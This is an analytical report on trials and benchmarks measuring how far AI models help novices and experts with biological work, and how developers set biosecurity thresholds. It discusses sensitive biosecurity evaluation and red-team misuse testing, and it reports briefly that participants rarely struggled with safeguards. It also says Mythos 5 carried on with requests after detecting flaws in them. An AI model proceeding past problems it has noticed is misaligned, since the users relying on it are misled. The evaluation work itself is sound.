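A model's score does not show what a person could do with the model. A novice might ask the wrong question or distrust a good answer, but might also do better than the model alone by working with it for hours. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, published a direct test of what novices could do with a model.

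The researchers recruited two groups. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific fields such as English, film, creative writing and psychology, worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Two of the ten had studied computing. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks. All 57 had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had already tested language models or written prompts for them, so they may have been better than average at using AI.

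In the control arm, participants could search the internet but had to avoid language models and Google's AI summaries. In the treatment arm, they could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could check one against another. The ten people in the first group alternated between the arms from task to task, so each served as their own comparison. The programmers each worked in one arm only, and most did a single task.

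| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Most time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Basic laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading papers and figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
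| World Class Biology | Research problems with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding problems in biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One virology design exercise in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

### What the novices gained

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, the value for no effect.

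However, the figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, because the interval given with it is for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. That is roughly three and a half times as high, or about 12 more correct answers in every 100. The effect is large by either measure, but the novices still got most of the answers wrong.

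On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. If every question had five statements, as in the earlier example, novices would have gone from judging about 55% of statements correctly to about 77%. The fivefold jump in the score may therefore come from a much smaller improvement in judgement, though still a notable one, since 55% is little better than guessing.

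The novices with models scored higher than the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had an expert average. On the human pathogen test, the novices scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The exception was molecular biology, where the novices scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

The novices outscored the experts under easier conditions. They had up to an hour and a half for a question that the experts had to answer in half an hour or less, and the experts could not use the models. The scores show that a novice with plenty of time and several models can do better on such questions than a hurried virologist without models, but not that the novice has become as skilled as the virologist.

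Models gave no measurable help with the long virology exercise. Participants with the internet alone averaged 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the published paper the exercise was based on, so participants only had to interpret it. If they are right, much of a model's value lies in finding and assembling the right sources, and a group that already has them would gain less. But this was a single exercise, and the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

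The wider result has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the 206 questions in the first six task sets, so the trial covers few kinds of novice. All participants knew which arm they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found questions and answers from two public tests online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for all of such a large difference, but they make its exact size less certain than the interval suggests.

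Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and conclude that such protections hardly reduce dangerous use. In its own summary, Scale AI says more cautiously that refusals did not appear to limit access to most of the relevant information. This is the better reading, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a legitimate biology student might ask, rather than requesting help with a weapon.

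### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had models to help them. It scored 49.2% on molecular biology, compared with 25.3% for the novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42.2%.

Participants did not fully trust the models, so they did not copy the models' answers. About 83% tried to verify what a model had told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Checking an answer requires some ability to recognise the right one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

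The trial may therefore understate how much AI can now help a novice with paper tasks. If people learn to trust models more, their scores should rise towards the models' own, even if the models don't improve. But a person who copies answers has not learned any biology, so as novices' scores approach the models', the test increasingly measures the model rather than the person. That makes it a poor guide to laboratory work, where copying an answer is not enough to make an experiment succeed.

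The trial also gives some support to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that novices cannot tell good advice from bad. Novices rejected correct answers and were often sure of wrong ones. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could waste weeks of work.

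Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended problems. They may be right, but this is one of the two tests whose questions participants had found online. The novices also had up to four hours and web access, while the models working alone answered from a single prompt.

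### The UK institute's results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and published the main trends it found in December 2025. Models have to write their own answers in its tests, which addresses one weakness of multiple-choice questions. The institute also keeps its questions private, so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

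According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on its biology questions, and the best models now score up to 60% higher, which would put them at about 61%. On biology troubleshooting, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or roughly 83%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at troubleshooting from images, such as photographs of laboratory results.

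AISI also asked people without expertise to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology task. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those using the internet alone. That increase in odds would raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%, or one of 50% to about 82%.

Language models score the protocols, and they may reward text that merely sounds right. To check, the institute had a laboratory test selected protocols, and it reports that they were feasible. This is stronger evidence than any multiple-choice score, but it shows only that the instructions can work, and a novice may still be unable to follow them.

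The models also struggled to complete a common laboratory design task. They could find the separate pieces of DNA needed but, for example, joined them in the wrong order. This suggests a model can be far ahead of experts on separate questions and still fail when it has to combine the answers. AISI says that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give.

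By October 2026 the institute was also studying specialised biological tools, some of which developers keep partly secret to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built with SecureBio, of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If agents can, secrecy will protect less than developers hope. In another study that month, AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

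### From a high score to a real danger

Saturation is a growing problem for all these tests. A test is saturated when models score too highly for it to distinguish a better model from a worse one, or a merely helpful model from a dangerous one. Cai said that models had passed expert level on several biology tests within two years. Once a model scores far above the experts, a few more points are weak evidence that it would help an attacker more.

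The questions also have known answers, and each question's writer has already decided which details matter. In a real laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong and describe it accurately before a model can help. If the novice leaves out the important detail, the model may give a good answer to a different problem from the one the novice has. AISI's image questions reduce this difficulty but don't remove it, because somebody still chose the image.

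Most of the tasks are also short. The longest in the trial took 13 hours, whereas a weapons project would probably take months, and early mistakes could spoil later work. For related reasons, SecureBio has been moving from single questions towards what its *2025 in Review* calls "agentic evaluation methods", in which a model uses tools to carry out a task with many steps.

People who worry about AI and biological weapons can fairly reply that models have kept overcoming the limits sceptics pointed to. In early 2024 it was still reasonable to say that a model added little to a search engine. That year, models outperformed AISI's experts on biology questions, did so on troubleshooting by mid-year, and wrote feasible protocols by the end of the year. In 2025 they interpreted laboratory images better than experts. Given this record, it would be unwise to assume that models will keep failing to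 combine the parts of a design.

But all of these limits concerned what models could do on paper, so the fact that models have overcome them is much weaker evidence about physical work. The 153 novices in the laboratory trial, who gained no significant uplift, had models of about the same generation as those in Zhang's trial, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The trials' different results are what one would expect if practical skill still mattered a great deal, although the laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful effect.

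Paper tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that cannot answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide a novice through a whole project, so a low score is reassuring. A high score removes that reassurance but does not show that the novice would succeed. The 2024 studies therefore no longer support the claim that models add little to what a novice can find on the internet, and the 2026 trial cannot establish that models enable a novice to make a weapon.

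## The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to put novices in a laboratory to find out whether good answers on paper lead to success there. Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in the summer of 2025, in the largest trial of its kind so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with AI models were no more likely to complete the main set of tasks than those with only the internet.

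The trial is strong evidence against the large gain that most experts had predicted. But it was too small to reliably detect a moderate gain, and several secondary results suggest the models helped a little.

### How the trial worked

The organisers recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, none of whom had spent more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most (81%) were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were new to laboratory work but not to science. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with 100 in the general population, and higher scorers did better at the one task for which the researchers checked this. The volunteers were therefore likely to do better than the malicious but otherwise average people whom Amodei fears.

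The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to a group with the internet alone and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants had it for only the last two weeks. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four of its members reported using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

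Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. As precautions, the organisers used low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease, and kept the tasks biologically unconnected.

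Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not pick a more striking one after seeing the results. That outcome was success at all three tasks they regarded as the core of the sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers later changed the statistical test and lowered the pass mark for one task, but they did both before they knew who was in which group.

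The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, partly funded the trial. Hong and colleagues say their funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Results on the core tasks

Nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Five were among the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%), and four were among the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%).

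| | Internet alone | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Extension task | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the three core tasks together, the P value was 0.759. This means that if models made no difference, the model group would still do at least this well relative to the internet group about 76% of the time by chance. Researchers usually call a benefit significant only if that figure is below 5%.

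The 95% confidence interval on the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Active Site points out that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

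Most experts had expected quite different results. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with models. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. They were a small group, but it is odd that the people who knew the work best gave novices the highest chances of success.

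If 27% had been the true success rate with models, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecasters' figures imply that models would produce 15 more successes in every 100 people. The trial contradicts that gain, since its interval runs from about 10 fewer successes to 7 more. The figures also imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely (27 ÷ 12). The trial does not contradict that ratio, which lies inside its interval.

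The result also differs greatly from what one might have predicted from written tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised the odds of a correct answer 4.16-fold. If models had raised the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by the same factor, about 17 people with models would have finished.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

A result that isn't statistically significant is one that chance could easily have produced, so it doesn't show that models have no effect. How much it counts against a real effect depends on how large an effect had to be for the trial to detect it.

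Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of completions as fixed and calculates how often a random split of the participants would put at least as many completions in the model group as were observed. Five people with the internet alone completed the core tasks. If 12 people with models had done so, P would have been 0.064, just short of significance. With 13, it would have been 0.041. A significant benefit would therefore have required a completion rate of at least 16.9% in the model group, 2.57 times the internet group's rate.

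If models doubled a novice's chances, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the expected number of completions in the model group would be about 10. That is too few for the trial to detect the doubling unless chance also raised the model group's count or lowered the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Many people would call a doubling substantial help, but a trial like this would miss it almost two times in three.

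The actual result is somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than those percentages suggest, because the model group did slightly worse rather than slightly better. But a doubling is still within the confidence interval.

The trial was less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than pilot tests had suggested. They had assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with models. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. By a similar calculation, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 350 people in each group.

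### Signs of a modest benefit

The clearest sign that the models helped was in cell culture. In the model group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference of 13.5 percentage points that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

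The researchers tested cell culture and three other tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, which made a false positive more likely. Looking only at people who stayed to the end is unlikely to explain the result. It can mislead if models affect who drops out, but the attendance rule excluded 12 people from one group and 13 from the other.

The cell culture result also bears on the argument about tacit knowledge. People traditionally learn this skill from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Hong and colleagues describe this as much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. The result suggests that people can learn at least some supposedly tacit skills from the internet, with or without AI.

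The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Chance could explain this more easily than if the steps were independent, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted all four tasks. An early lead therefore carries over to later steps. A further analysis of how far each person got estimated the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

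The exception among the 22 was the last step of the second core task, which nobody could skip and still complete the core sequence. Models seem to have helped people start and make progress, but that matters little if everybody then stops at the same obstacle. With more than eight weeks, the people who were ahead might have finished more often, or the internet group might have caught up.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier interval's by coincidence.) They put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

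The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, even though the model group did slightly worse on them. The ratio is above 1 because the analysis also uses results from the tasks on which the model group did better. That is reasonable if AI helps in a similar way with all five tasks, but the second core task is a reason to doubt that it does. The pooled estimate is still the best available guess at the average effect, and it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

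### What participants thought of the models

Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group's belief that AI was helping them declined, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work does not explain why their opinions diverged. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

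A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which text conveys badly. Participants could also have photographed a problem and asked a model about it, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The average participant sent 23 prompts a day. Those who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although this comparison was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

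Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told The Economist that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This was a particular problem in the second core task, which depended on exact genetic sequences. People with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group did, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected models to help most with this task, raising the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%.

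In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. If wrong answers held the novices back in 2025, a repeat with newer models might find a larger effect. The size of the increase would depend on how many novices would still fail at the bench after receiving the right answer, and the conversations alone are not enough to determine that.

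### How far the result applies to an attacker

The models in the trial are now well out of date. Luca Righetti, another senior author, wrote in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Torres says newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences.

The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined person could. They had four hours of training in how to use AI and were not allowed to study the subject outside the sessions. Righetti points out that a trial like this measures a combination of what a model can do and how well people can use it. Torres's team would like to test "AI power users", who are skilled at getting the most out of models.

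Participants also had to work alone and could not ask anyone for help. An organised group can divide tasks by skill and keep trying for longer than 156 hours. But Aum Shinrikyo had staff and years to work and still failed, so more people and time do not guarantee success.

Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. They assessed each task separately, so nobody had to carry out a single project from beginning to end. The trial's virus is generally simpler to produce than influenza, and the participants did not have to hide their work.

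These features make AI look more useful than it is on some measures but not on others. Suppose that only one person in ten could obtain a suitable laboratory, with or without AI. The ratio between the two groups' success rates would stay the same, but a gain of 7 successes in 100 would shrink to less than 1. If AI also helps people to set up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues did not test, the trial left out part of its effect. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

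Righetti told The Economist that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. He is right that this is worrying, since many people would have expected none to succeed. But five of the nine who succeeded had no access to the models, so their success is mostly evidence about how much novices can learn by themselves, not about AI.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Scientists at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory had already published a much smaller experiment, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab to attempt a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet alone, and five also had OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024.

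Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed it. Tests of the final samples confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without.

Success on the first attempt was three times as common with AI, but if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 26% of the time. With one success in the internet group, all five people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. By the second attempt, the gap had shrunk to one person. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

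Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results "consistent with skills-based uplift" but accept that the pilot was too small to establish it. Their observations of how people used the models are more useful. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, volunteers found the video and audio distracting and mostly went back to text. The model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

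Romero-Severson and colleagues argue from this experience that such studies should focus on how AI changes people's work rather than aim mainly at statistical significance. They have a point, since knowing where novices go wrong would help developers decide what a model should refuse to explain. But governments and developers also need to know how large the effect is, and they cannot learn that from detailed observation of ten people.

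They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any effect of AI stands out. But the larger trial's core tasks were nearly that hard, and because the models did not make a dramatic difference, too few participants in either group completed them for the trial to measure a smaller one. A difficult task with many intermediate steps, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also favour, is a better choice.

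### What researchers have not yet tested

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of uplift that used 2026 models or one that tested experienced participants. The evidence on physical laboratory work comes from the trial with 153 novices, the Los Alamos pilot and a few other small or short studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The Economist reported in May that Torres's team planned a follow-up trial for later in the year, but no results have appeared.

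After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of people with access to AI models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030, according to Parry and colleagues. Even 11% would be only eight or nine people in a group of 77. If the forecasters are right, a repeat of the same size would probably find no significant difference again, which people could easily misread as proof that AI does not help.

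Righetti thinks there are so few trials mainly because it is hard to find capable people to run them. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year. He sees cost as a smaller problem, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the standard question sets. He suggests running a new trial about every six months, because developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Once the volunteers are in place, adding another AI model to a trial is straightforward.

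Developers are trying to make written tests more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data, including ambiguous images, from routine experiments, some of which failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better on these tasks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are closer to the help a novice needs when an experiment goes wrong, but the test does not involve novices.

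The lack of trials with experts may be the more serious gap. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is particularly concerned about people who already have some expertise. They are better than novices at spotting bad advice, though they need less help. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than those with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs stricter oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge.

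## How Anthropic and OpenAI judged whether their models had reached a threshold

Developers must decide on a new model's level of protection before anyone can run a laboratory trial with it. Since May 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have based these decisions mainly on question sets, written planning exercises and the opinions of small groups of experts.

### The first precautions, in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than its earlier models, including classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous biological content. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to make biological weapons, though it did not claim to have shown that the model would.

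Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of a controlled trial that provided some of the evidence. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63%, with substantially fewer critical failures.

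Anthropic had decided that a fivefold increase would mean significant extra risk. But five times 25% is 125%, so if the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached that threshold, however dangerous it was. Opus 4's failure to reach it was therefore not reassuring, and Anthropic was right to add the protections anyway.

The company had also run a laboratory study in 2024, in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, and all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. A study of that size could have detected only a very large effect.

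OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This does not imply a Critical rating in biology, which OpenAI's framework rates separately.

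Google DeepMind also has a threshold for help with such weapons, along with a lower "alert threshold" meant to give early warning. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold. Its evidence was narrower than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research organisation Epoch AI counted the tests each company had published. Automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Epoch AI also found that the companies gave too little information about most of their other tests for outsiders to interpret the results.

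Trials with people were rare. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute had assessed Anthropic and six other developers, and it credited none of the six with a trial like Anthropic's. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 was 18 months old by then.

### What "cannot rule out" means

A high score on a paper task does not prove that a model is dangerous, so the developer still has to judge how likely the danger is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has reached the lower threshold. Every model at the threshold would pass a certain test, and so would half of the models below it. If the new model passes, the chance that it has reached the threshold rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or one in three. The developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, although it probably has not.

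When a company treats the threshold as reached, it decides to protect the model as if the model had reached it. A one-in-three chance of the model giving substantial help to terrorists would be ample reason to do that. The factual claim that the model has reached the threshold needs evidence that people with basic training get much closer to a working weapon with the model than without it. Neither company has published such evidence. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices did not find it either, though the models it tested are now old.

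Since then, Anthropic's judgements have mostly been of the "treated as reached" kind. *CB Threat Models* records Mythos Preview, from April 2026, as having "likely crossed" the lower threshold. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Mythos 5, stated that it was hard to say "with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed that threshold. Mythos 5 was more capable overall, so the more cautious wording does not mean that the danger had fallen.

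| Date | Model | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule it out | Not reached |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely reached | Not reached |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but a close judgement |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
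| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Conservatively" treated as reached | Not reached |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Protections kept in place | Not reached |

Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' 22%. On two longer virology planning tasks, where Anthropic regards anything above 80% as notable, it scored 77% and 91%. The 77% was slightly below Mythos Preview's 81%, a drop Anthropic attributes to shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded. Anthropic says that, given the model's general strength and the experts' reports, it would have assumed that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold unless it found compelling evidence to the contrary. By 2026, then, Anthropic assumed that its strongest models had reached the threshold, whereas in 2025 it had asked whether it could still rule this out.

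Anthropic does not assume this of every new model. It says, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give "limited" help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons.

Once the protections are in place, a developer has less reason to find out whether a model has really reached the lower threshold. Anthropic says it may then go into less detail on the question, because its overall assessment of risk no longer depends much on the answer. This is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but outsiders who want to know whether a novice would succeed may never find out from the developers.

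The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts, is equally cautious. It says that developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make biological weapons, and that it is difficult to tell how much material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. It does not say that any model has enabled a novice to make one.

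### Trials with trained biologists

To judge the higher threshold, Anthropic has to test people who already know a lot of biology. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reports a virology trial in which people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In the trial of Mythos Preview, with 33 participants, biologists with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders did not consider any plan fully viable.

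The ratio for Mythos Preview is 0.64 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.7. That is lower than the ratios for Opus 4.5 (1.97) and Opus 4 (2.53), although the models had improved. The tasks and participants differed, so the ratios do not show that newer models help less. Because the internet score was 0.37, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 2.7.

An average score is also a poor measure of whether a plan would work, because graders can give most of the marks to a plan with one mistake that would make it fail. The Mythos Preview trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped biologists write better plans, but much weaker evidence about their chances of making anything.

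For Mythos 5, Anthropic assembled five teams of three, each with a biologist, a specialist in operations and a skilled user of AI. The teams reported that the model gave them moderate to high "uplift", or help, at most stages, but no team produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that had only the internet, so the uplift ratings are the teams' own estimates. A parallel chemistry trial compared seven people who had the model with a comparison group of three.

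### Could generalists match specialists?

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was near the higher threshold came from a defensive task. The consultancy Frontier Design organised a plant biology exercise for six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in the field. Each biologist worked with an expert in language models. They had 16 hours to write a research strategy, which independent experts then graded.

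Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could let generalists replace world-leading specialists on at least some tasks.

Six teams are very few for such a conclusion. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The result is compatible with Anthropic's view that the model made the teams equal, but also with a modest advantage for the specialists that luck hid. Every team used Mythos 5, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. The estimate of working days is the graders' judgement, as nobody timed a team without AI.

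Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. Anthropic reports that the specialists scored slightly higher this time, although the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. The strongest generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished without the model. Together, the two exercises suggest that Mythos models greatly narrow the gap between generalists and specialists on a written research plan, but the exercises are too small to show whether the gap has closed.

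Experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 to test its limits for Anthropic were less impressed. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and their plans were judged only marginally feasible.

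A rating of 2 is well below the higher threshold, but help with neighbouring fields could still matter to a group with gaps like Aum Shinrikyo's. Anthropic says that spotting many of the model's mistakes takes significant expertise, so such a group might not notice them.

The latest exercise, for Mythos 5.2, included a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. The AI blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A team with expertise in such viruses wrote the highest-rated report, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thirteen of the 16 participants in this scenario said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.

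Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for those made with Opus 5.5, a model from September. The much higher estimate for Mythos 5 came from a different task, so it does not show that newer models save less time. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 also had not reached the higher threshold. Opus 5.5 did worse, so by the same standard it had not reached the threshold either.

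### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5, the version on general sale, had extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of vetted partners could use Mythos 5 itself. The company judged that the underlying model had not reached the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

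The two statements can both be true because Anthropic's higher threshold concerns replacing scarce experts, and a model can help a team without replacing anybody. If a model halves the time a team's leading specialist needs, the team gains a great deal but still needs her. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 would speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of making a novel weapon. It also thinks the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas, but not in most.

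The company gave two main reasons for judging that Mythos 5 fell short. The model was good at combining and extending published ideas but seldom produced anything that reviewers thought was really new. It also had poor strategic judgement. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, made over-optimistic plans and carried on with requests even after detecting flaws in them. A team could correct some of this only if it had an expert.

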